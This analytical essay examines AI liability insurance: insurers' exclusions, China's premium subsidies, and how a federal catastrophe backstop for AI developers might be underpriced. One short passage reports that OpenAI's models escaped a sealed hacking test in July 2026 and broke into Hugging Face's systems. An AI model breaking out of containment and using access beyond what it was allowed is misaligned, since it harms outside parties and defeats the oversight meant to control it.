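Most business insurance covers losses from AI only because insurers have not excluded them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it arose because they wrote their standard policies before generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, came into wide use. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, gave them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. Gregory Allen gives both figures in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

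Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it. Insurers are filing largely in the United States and not in Britain, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*. But some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley's proposed clause excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

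In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a comparison of 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business policy. It marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap, because no company needs every policy to cover every loss. If hiring software discriminates against applicants, the company needs its employment policy to pay, and employment policies still covered such claims. Cyber policies still covered privacy breaches, and general liability policies covered injuries, though the January clauses could now remove that cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products and exclusions and also found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and exclusion.

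Insurers that explicitly cover AI sell small amounts. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to the Financial Times. By comparison, a nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which is also the most the law can require for a rocket launch. Allen instead compares AI cover with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, but that settlement arose from how Anthropic obtained training material, so it is a poor guide to the cost of accidents. Private insurers seem willing to risk a few hundred million dollars on one customer in any of these industries. Reactor owners and launch companies have a further layer of protection above that, and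 AI developers have nothing comparable.

An AI system can harm people who have no contract with its developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote.

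In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect private insurers to close the gap. They call worries about insuring AI liability "either exaggerated or unwarranted." Existing policies already cover some AI claims without mentioning AI, and they predict that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to treat each kind of liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind does not determine how courts treat the others. The insurer CFC gave them some support in June 2026, when it added explicit AI cover to seven product lines without help from the US government.

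Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that one defective model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, whereas cyber breaches do not automatically spread between companies. Yet he also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as an example of the simultaneous losses he fears. Cyber insurance survived that outage, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's position on ordinary losses but does not show that private insurers would cover damage of tens of billions of dollars.

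### Insurance as industrial policy

Allen argues more broadly that "AI insurance policy is a form of AI industrial policy." He points to 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted without a blockade. Many American businesses likewise refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance. If insurers exclude AI, he reasons, companies will adopt it more slowly, and insurers will have set national AI policy by accident. China is using insurance to speed adoption. Allen thinks the race depends on how widely companies can use AI as well as on who builds the best models, so slower adoption would cause the United States to fall behind.

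The comparison with tankers is strained. A ship without liability cover could not unload, whereas no general rule stops a company from using a chatbot without AI insurance. How much exclusions matter will depend on whether customers and lenders start demanding AI cover specifically. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, including China, more than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. This is evidence of demand, but it does not show that companies would give up AI if they could not insure it. Allen's slowdown is still a forecast, because many businesses will not learn what their insurers exclude until their next renewal.

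Allen discloses that the nonprofit Fathom paid for his research. Fathom developed the idea of independent verification organizations, licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards, and Allen recommends that governments license them. The funding is a reason to discount that recommendation somewhat. It is also a reason to discount his view that insurers' biggest problem is their inability to see how customers use AI, because verification is the remedy for that problem. Fathom has no obvious stake in his account of China. Allen also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, but mainly because many claims could come at once, not because of Chinese competition.

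### What China pays for

On March 2, 2026, four Chinese agencies published 20 measures to expand what they call sci-tech insurance. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) lists measures to better share the risks in major technological breakthroughs and to make insurance policies simpler and more affordable for small technology companies. People's Daily's *China rolls out 20 measures to boost sci-tech insurance* names AI as a priority, along with chips, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. The agencies say they aim for self-reliance in science and technology, so Beijing treats insurance as a means of competing.

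Allen writes that Beijing is building a national "risk-reserve system" to keep its firms from running short of insurance. Neither Xinhua nor People's Daily mentions a reserve in its summary of the measures. People's Daily describes a national coordination mechanism, and Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026) interprets the measures as the state asking insurers to share the burden of uncertain research, which is different from backing insurers with public money.

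The public money mainly subsidizes premiums. The main national scheme dates from 2015 and was designed for new machinery, because factories are reluctant to buy the first unit of an untested model. The maker buys insurance that protects the customer if the machine proves defective, and the government refunds part of the premium. Under the original rules, the central government refunded 80 percent of premiums of up to 3 percent of the machine's value, for at most three years. For a machine worth 100 million yuan (about $14.5 million), the premium could reach 3 million yuan a year, of which the state would pay 2.4 million.

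The scheme continues under new rules. According to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's economic commission, the industry ministry sets the subsidy as a proportion of the machine's value, and the maker can claim it only after delivering the machine and paying the whole premium. Since 2024 the ministries have also required insurers to aim for premiums that cover their costs with a small profit, according to *2025 科技保险发展分析报告* (Yan and Qiu, 2026), a yearly review of Chinese technology insurance. The insurance is therefore supposed to be sold at full price, with the state paying part of it, as the FAA did when it refunded airlines' premium increases in 2001.

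Yan and Qiu credit the scheme with helping to get Chinese chipmaking tools, including a low-energy ion implanter, into the factories of leading chip manufacturers. Shanghai's science commission counts 286 insured projects in the city with 110.7 billion yuan of cover. Neither compares the insured machines with similar ones sold without a subsidy, so the number of sales the scheme caused is unknown. American export controls also gave Chinese chip factories a reason to try domestic tools by limiting what they could buy abroad.

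Local governments have their own schemes, which Yan and Qiu and the newspaper Shanghai Securities News (2026) describe. Some pay the whole premium:

| Scheme | What the insurance covers | Public share of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| National equipment scheme, 2015 rules | Defects in the first units of new machinery | 80 percent |
| Chengdu | Research and development risks | 70 percent |
| Shenzhen | 21 types of technology insurance | Up to 1 million yuan |
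| Haidian district, Beijing | Property, research liability and cyber risks of technology companies | All |
| Suzhou high-tech zone | Cyber risks of 35 companies, 300,000 yuan of cover each on average | All |

The sums behind these percentages can be small. In one year Shanghai paid 24.7 million yuan of premium subsidies to 436 recipients, about $8,200 each. The reported totals for cover are far larger, but they cannot all count the same things. Xinhua gave about 8 trillion yuan for 2025, and Securities Daily (2026) reported 8.7 trillion for the first eight months of 2026, up 66.9 percent. In Shanghai Securities News, China Life's property insurance company alone claimed 13.7 trillion yuan of cover for technology customers. Yan and Qiu put leading insurers' 2025 premiums for technical risk itself, such as failed research or pilot production, only on the order of 100 million yuan, or about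 $15 million.

The Chinese press describes insurers with much the same doubts as American ones, although Allen writes that "Chinese firms face no such squeeze." Shanghai Securities News described recent progress as a shift from not daring to insure new technology to insuring it in groups. Insurers formed eight such groups in the first eight months of 2026, including the country's first for the AI industry in May, because a single company would struggle to bear an extreme loss. A senior manager at a large insurer told the newspaper that the industry lacked data and specialists.

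The Chinese subsidies also mainly help a company insure its own failed research or reassure the buyer of its product, while the American dispute is largely about claims from people whom AI has harmed. China's state-controlled insurer PICC has tried out policies for some claims of that kind, where generative AI infringes copyright or damages a reputation. But an American program modeled on China's would mostly refund part of the premium for, say, a guarantee that a new diagnostic tool meets its promised accuracy, and would not commit the Treasury to paying for a catastrophe.

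China's subsidies may not be permanent either, since Yan and Qiu recommend reducing public support for cyber, intellectual property and commercial space insurance as those markets mature. If China follows that advice, the United States would be trying to match subsidies that China expects to withdraw in part.

### Guarantees for lenders and cover for victims

People use the word "backstop" for two different promises. A financing backstop, such as a loan guarantee, pays lenders when a company cannot repay its debts. A catastrophe backstop pays victims when a company's product causes more damage than the company and its insurers can cover. An AI developer could go bankrupt without hurting anyone, or cause a disaster while still able to repay its loans. The federal budget normally records the expected cost of a loan guarantee but not that of a catastrophe backstop.

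The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on October 17, 2025, for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear plants because people are nervous about them, even if the plants are safe, and asked whether AI companies would end up the same way. Altman replied that when something becomes large enough, the government is in effect the insurer of last resort, "as we've seen in various financial crises." He expected this to happen with AI but did not expect the government to issue policies. Cowen said he feared that the government would become the insurer of first resort. Altman said he did not want that either and later added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

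Altman's example mixes the two promises, because governments in financial crises mostly rescued companies and their creditors, not people injured by a product. Under his position, the government would write no policy, so it would collect no premium and could not demand safer conduct as a condition of cover, a consequence he did not discuss. If it paid after a disaster anyway, the company would have had the protection for free. Neither man mentioned China in this exchange.

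The public dispute three weeks later was about protecting lenders. On November 5, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She said a government "backstop" would lower the cost of borrowing. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major developers, and if one failed the others would take its place.

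Altman also wrote that day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In an October 27 letter to the White House, OpenAI had made a related request for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the AI build-out. In that letter it did cite China, presenting the aid as a way to counter Chinese industrial policy.

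Sacks's answer is a good reason not to rescue a particular company's lenders, even in a race, because the country can compete without that company. But victims gain nothing when a competitor replaces the developer that harmed them, so his answer does not settle the question of catastrophe cover.

### Where the race enters official policy

The White House has put the race at the center of its AI policy without proposing public insurance. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, described a contest for global dominance and called for lighter regulation, faster data center construction and more exports of American AI to allies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win. According to Allen, Washington still had no stated position in mid-2026 on whether AI insurance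 should expand or contract.

Members of Congress have disagreed about who should bear AI losses. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers published details of how their systems work. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would instead let people sue AI companies under a federal product liability law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would make large developers hire licensed verifiers and override state laws on AI development for three years. The provisions Allen describes deal with inspection, not with paying for damage.

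Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, would go further on liability. A developer whose system passed verification would be presumed not liable for the harms the verifier had checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed serious risks. For victims without such evidence, the presumption would work much like a liability cap of zero, with no treasury money to cover losses above it. Allen argues for the bill as a way to encourage verification, not to compete with China.

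Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. He argues that insurers' scrutiny would push developers to invest in safety precautions.

OpenAI has tied liability to China more directly. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, it asked for liability protections, though not insurance, for companies that joined a voluntary federal program. The protections would include relief from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. OpenAI argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws.

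## Whether a public AI backstop would be priced below its cost

Some industry officials want the US government to back AI companies' liabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Congress had not passed any AI law by mid-October 2026, so a public price for such cover exists only in proposals. Most of these proposals give more detail on who should bear each part of a loss than on what the government should charge for its part.

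### What the proposals say about price

Trout's 2024 plan for government indemnity is the most specific. Every developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters and take the odds from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Because developers have a reason to call their own models safe, Trout would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Each respondent then does best by answering honestly, if most of the others do too. Trout would fill the panel mostly with independent experts and might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

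The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but if most of them shared a mistaken belief about the odds, the price they reported could still be far too low. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power behind a model. If the fee depended only on computing power, it would have the fault he finds in the 1957 nuclear fee, because a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model.

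Trout would spend the fees on public programs, including one that tops up developers' own contributions to safety research. This need not weaken developers' incentive to be careful, as long as the research money a developer gets doesn't depend on the fee it paid. But spending the fees would leave the government without a reserve for claims. A reserve matters less for the worst disasters Trout has in mind, up to human extinction, because no government could pay those claims anyway, and there the fee works as a tax on risk.

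In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that lawmakers make AI developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance, and cap their liability. He writes that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's potential benefits to others "justify keeping premiums affordable." Those benefits may justify a subsidy, but keeping premiums low gives the most dangerous developer the largest subsidy.

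He defends the cap by noting that bankruptcy already limits liability, so victims lose nothing from a cap set well above what a developer could pay. He mentions $200 billion as a level above which more liability would probably not make developers more careful. That may have been far more than any developer could pay in 2024. Khomyn reports in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that Anthropic now expects to list its shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A disaster would reduce that value, perhaps drastically, but a cap fixed in dollars can become a valuable subsidy within two years if the company grows fast enough.

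Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a public scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, with a pricing model and oversight. She wants AI to keep progressing and its victims to be compensated. A premium at full cost is compatible with both aims, but officials disappointed by AI's progress could easily cut it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) describes layered cover for AI catastrophes, with private insurers at the bottom, the developers' own money above them and the government on top. Allen's CSIS report summarizes the plan as roughly $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout et al. call their proportions illustrative and give no price for the government layer. They say the government could ask for security requirements, transparency or premium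 contributions in return, so developers might meet conditions on their conduct instead of paying premiums.

The authors know the danger of a low price. They call the federal terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it made customers less careful. But many of them have a commercial interest. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Not all the authors endorse every claim. The insurers and developers don't have much reason to suggest a high price, because the insurers would sell the bottom layer of coverage and gain if someone else took the top, and the developers would gain from a low price.

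Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop but to collect data on AI incidents before authorizing it, because lawmakers would otherwise not know what risk they were taking on. That is sensible for routine losses, but thousands of wrong medical codes or fraudulent invoices would teach an insurer little about the odds of a $100 billion disaster. Allen also says that if private insurers prove able to cope, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This repeats the error of cash accounting, which counts the payouts but not the risk the government bears.

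Other writers would have AI companies provide the backstop instead of the government. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer could not, with riskier companies paying more. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, favors a mutual insurer, owned by its customers and funded by the developers. In both plans the companies carry one another's risk, so the government would not set a price that could be too low.

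Friedman would prefer to bankrupt the responsible company before charging the others, but he allows exceptions, partly because foreign competitors might acquire a failed developer's staff and assets. Even a plan without public money can therefore spare a company some of its own losses to keep foreign competitors from gaining.

### What the nuclear law promises

Several of these papers recommend a nuclear model that differs somewhat from the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues write that reactor accidents have three layers of cover and that the government pays the third. Allen says that the federal government "stands behind both" private layers. The government did provide such cover for large reactors before 1982 and still does for very small ones, but for today's large reactors the law provides no government money above the industry's limit of about $16.3 billion. *Catastrophic Liability*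 (2025) is closer to the law in describing the act as a cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry, although reactor owners, not insurers, would supply most of the money.

The error matters for price. Under the law as Allen describes it, AI developers would receive a government promise that they could reasonably pay for. The actual law would instead give them a liability cap, which is worth about the same to them but leaves victims with no firm claim above it. If Congress copied the actual law, it could truthfully say it had committed no public money while giving developers the same subsidy.

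The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, is a better example of a layered scheme with public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million in private insurance, €500 million in national cover and €300 million backed jointly by several states. The minimum total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American limit.

### An invented AI backstop

Suppose that five developers face one kind of AI disaster, which would do $100 billion of damage to other people. This example is invented. Insurers pay the first $500 million and a pool of the five developers pays the next $20 billion, so private money covers $20.5 billion and the government pays $79.5 billion. If such a disaster has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, the expected cost to the government is:

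$79.5 billion × 1/200 = $397.5 million a year

That comes to about $80 million for each developer. The table repeats the calculation for other odds and adds the risk loads used earlier for catastrophe bonds and private disaster deals.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected cost to the government | Fee per developer, no risk load | With a 160 percent load | With a 400 percent load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
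| 1 in 1,000 | $80 million | $16 million | $41 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 200 | $398 million | $80 million | $207 million | $398 million |
| 1 in 20 | $3.98 billion | $795 million | $2.07 billion | $3.98 billion |

The largest developers could afford most of these fees. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. For a company with $65 billion of revenue, an $80 million fee is about 0.12 percent of revenue and a $795 million fee is 1.2 percent. Only the highest fee, at about 6 percent, looks like a serious burden, and if disasters were that likely, discouraging some development would be part of the fee's purpose. Smaller developers would find an equal share harder to pay.

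Equal shares also subsidize riskier developers, even if the program covers its costs. Suppose four of the five developers are careful and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the disaster in a given year, while the careless fifth has a 3 in 1,000 chance. The combined chance is still about 1 in 200. Risk-based fees would be about $40 million a year for each careful developer and $239 million for the fifth. If all five paid $80 million, the government would break even, but the careless developer would save $159 million a year at the others' expense. In a voluntary program, the careful developers would have good reason to leave.

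The industry pool might also collect less than it is owed. The nuclear pool spreads its payments over 95 reactors and several years, but the five AI developers would each owe $4 billion just when the disaster had frightened customers and investors away from all of them. If the pool collected only half of its $20 billion and the government made up the rest, the government's expected cost at an annual disaster risk of 1 in 200 would rise to about $448 million a year. A fee set without allowing for this shortfall would be about 11 percent too low.

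### Why the price might be too low

Chinese premium subsidies are a weak argument for giving American developers cheap cover. They mostly support insurance for failed research and defective products, often in small amounts, and an $80 million fee would be unlikely to decide a contest between companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But developers could easily make the argument, and weak arguments have been enough before when the cost was small or hard to see. Rocket companies, for example, still pay nothing for federal cover although the American industry now leads the world.

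There would be no past losses to show that an AI fee was too low. In the 1970s, a government study estimated that serious reactor incidents would occur at a fiftieth of the rate insurers expected. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites this gap to argue that private insurers can judge rare risks better than officials. If officials underestimated the hypothetical AI disaster by the same factor, they would put a 1 in 200 risk at 1 in 10,000, and the fee would fall from $80 million to $1.6 million per developer.

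The program could go ten years without a disaster even if its premium were far too low. If the disaster had a 1 in 20 chance each year, there would be a 60 percent chance of a decade without one. At $80 million per developer, the program would by then have collected about $4 billion and paid nothing, and developers would probably call the cover overpriced even though its expected cost was nearly $40 billion.

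Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, suggests a way to gather evidence sooner. The federal terrorism program already asks insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container at an industrial port, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for AI catastrophes. It would help show whether a disaster might cost $10 billion or $100 billion, but insurers can estimate the damage from a given event without estimating how often it will happen. In the invented example, the damage stays fixed and the odds alone change the fee fiftyfold.

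Catastrophe bond prices could provide evidence about the odds of a disaster, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how AI developers could issue such bonds. Suppose investors demanded 3 percent a year to bear the risk of the invented disaster, and that this was 2.6 times the expected loss, the average ratio for catastrophe bonds in June 2026. The implied chance of the disaster would be about 1.15 percent a year, or 1 in 87, and the government's layer would cost about $920 million a year before any load. Trout and colleagues doubt that outside investors know enough about AI companies to judge such bonds, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Even so, a small bond issue would give lawmakers a figure to compare with the fee developers proposed.

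Cash accounting would hide the cost of charging a low fee, and the benefits would go to a few companies with the means to lobby for them. At odds of 1 in 20, free cover would be worth $795 million a year to each of the five developers and cost the average American household about $30 a year. Insurers would probably support a backstop because, unlike the federal airline program, it would pay only for losses above what private policies cover.

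Congress could also avoid setting a price by capping developers' liability for the hypothetical disaster at $20.5 billion. At odds of 1 in 200, the cap would be worth $398 million a year to developers, the same as a free backstop, but victims would bear the losses above the cap.

Trout offers a partial defense of even an underpriced program. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help, so developers already have some free protection. Suppose that without a program, Congress would pay the $79.5 billion after half of such catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 200 each year, taxpayers bear an expected cost of about $199 million a year and receive nothing for it. A formal program that always paid and charged developers $100 million a year would leave taxpayers with a net expected cost of about $298 million a year. They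 would be better off only if the fees exceeded $199 million, half of the program's expected cost. Victims would gain whatever the fees, because they could count on being paid.

### Reasons to expect a proper price or no program

AI developers do not need cheap insurance to enter the business. Reactor owners told Congress that they would not build without protection, but AI companies are raising and spending enormous sums with almost none. Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that insurers "in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but it has not stopped the offering. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so,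 but his account suggests that developers could pay for more cover than insurers offer.

The investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because some investors may be counting on a rescue. A government can also underprice insurance for an industry that already exists, as Congress did for the airlines. Trout and colleagues argue for protecting such an industry. They estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using AI.

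Total losses were a much smaller multiple of direct losses in their main precedent, the September 11 attacks. They put the direct losses at $56 billion and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion, less than three times as much. They attribute most of the loss to a "fear factor" among consumers, and insurance is only one of several influences on how an economy recovers. Federal help in 2001 may have kept the total down, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger multiple for AI. But the danger of a sudden withdrawal is a reason to make cover available, which the government could do at full price.

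Officials have publicly refused to protect AI companies from their losses. The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout in 2025. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI developers and told them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." The next month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration was embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Bessent's statement is better evidence than Sacks's because it concerned responsibility for harm, not just rescuing lenders.

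Such refusals are easy to make before a disaster, however. Within eleven days of the 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law that limited airlines' liability and expanded federal insurance. Bessent's position makes a cheap backstop unlikely in the near term, but it would not bind him after a catastrophe, much less his successors.

The security incidents of 2026 have also made lawmakers more interested in controlling developers than in protecting them. *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings* (Rozen 2026) reported calls for new rules in September. On October 7 a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande 2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic has circulated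 a bill that would require outside evaluation of powerful models. It would also let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

A public backstop can have both strict conditions and a low price. In 1957 Congress gave reactor owners cheap indemnity in the same law that required public safety reviews. Conditions can also save the government money. A testing rule that cut the odds of the hypothetical disaster from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 would save it about $199 million a year. But Congress can require testing without offering cover in exchange, so a developer's agreement to testing is a poor reason to lower its premium. Developers whose models passed a government review might even argue that the government should share the blame and the cost if something went wrong.

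Developers may also gain more by using the race argument to win faster data center construction or relief from state rules. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would provide such relief. A company that wants power plants and a single set of rules may not use its influence to save $80 million a year. But preemption, the overriding of state law, could protect developers from claims, because people harmed by AI usually sue under state law. A bill that blocked those lawsuits without creating a federal right to sue would work like a liability cap of zero, while a bill that blocked only state safety rules would not affect them.

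### Reactors, airlines and AI developers

| | Reactors in 1957 | Airlines in 2001 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the industry | No large private plant yet running | Long established, with weak demand after the attacks | Operating and growing fast |
| Private cover for harm to others | About $60 million for one accident | Broad and cheap until insurers canceled it | Up to about $300 million for OpenAI; some insurers adding exclusions |
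| Why companies needed cover | Owners and suppliers said they would not take part without it | Lessors and many airports required it | No general requirement |
| Record of large losses | None for private reactors | Some bombings and hijackings, but nothing on the scale of September 11 | Lawsuits and security breaches, but no loss near $100 billion |
| Foreign competition | Britain and the Soviet Union ahead in nuclear electricity | Foreign governments insuring their own airlines | China subsidizing premiums for new technology |
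| Price that Congress set | $30 per thousand thermal kilowatts | From 2002, at most twice the June premium | None |

The resemblance to airlines matters more for whether underpriced cover would begin. Like airlines in August 2001, AI developers have customers and revenue and rely on insurance that would not remain available after a disaster. If Congress wanted to keep AI services running after a catastrophe, it would have to act within days, without time to estimate a new price. It would be easiest to reuse an old price, as the FAA did in its rule for replacing canceled airline policies.

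AI's resemblance to nuclear reactors matters more for how long the low price would last. Airlines left the federal program when private insurers offered better terms. Private insurers may well come to cover the lower layers of AI losses, and Trout and colleagues think that a loss in the low tens of billions would strain the private market but not exceed its capacity. Above that, developers would have no private price to compare with the government's, and the program could continue for decades, as the nuclear cap has.

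Competition with China looks less important than either. In the earlier American programs, rivalry helped win votes and defend existing cover, but there is little sign that it set the price. The race argument alone therefore seems unlikely to produce cheap federal AI insurance before a disaster. It is more likely to help developers obtain a liability cap or broad preemption, which Congress can grant without setting a price. After a disaster, an underpriced program would be likely with or without the race argument, which could then be used to oppose raising the price.

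### Signs of underpricing in a bill

A fee set in dollars by statute, or capped at a past year's level, would be a warning sign of underpricing. If expected damage doubled each year, a fee that covered the whole cost at the start would cover only an eighth of it after three years. AI may change that quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can finish without help has been doubling about every four months, though the damage from failures need not grow at the same rate. A fee that officials reset every year from new estimates would be safer, especially if a private underwriter had to bear part of each loss at the same price.

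An AI bill could also push premiums down by requiring officials to weigh American competitiveness or keep premiums affordable, which would make the AI race a direct reason to charge less. Loose wording, such as the airline law's "to the extent practical," would also let officials charge less for that reason.

Lawmakers could also check whether the bill's budget clause requires the agency to record the expected cost of each promise when it makes the promise. If it does, a fee below that cost would be visible in the first year.

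Some subsidies would come from the rules for paying claims. If a cabinet secretary could decide after a disaster whether the program applied, nobody could price the cover in advance. Allen warns that vague triggers can also lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses, and they settled only in January 2024. Allen wants a bill to define what kind of AI failure and what size of loss would trigger the program, and which official would certify it. Lawmakers would also need to check whether the industry's share rises with inflation and who pays if a member of the pool goes bankrupt.

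An expiry date offers less protection than it seems to if models trained before it keep their cover, as existing reactors did when the nuclear law lapsed. An AI bill could avoid this by ending cover for every model on that date, or by letting officials raise the fee for models already in use.
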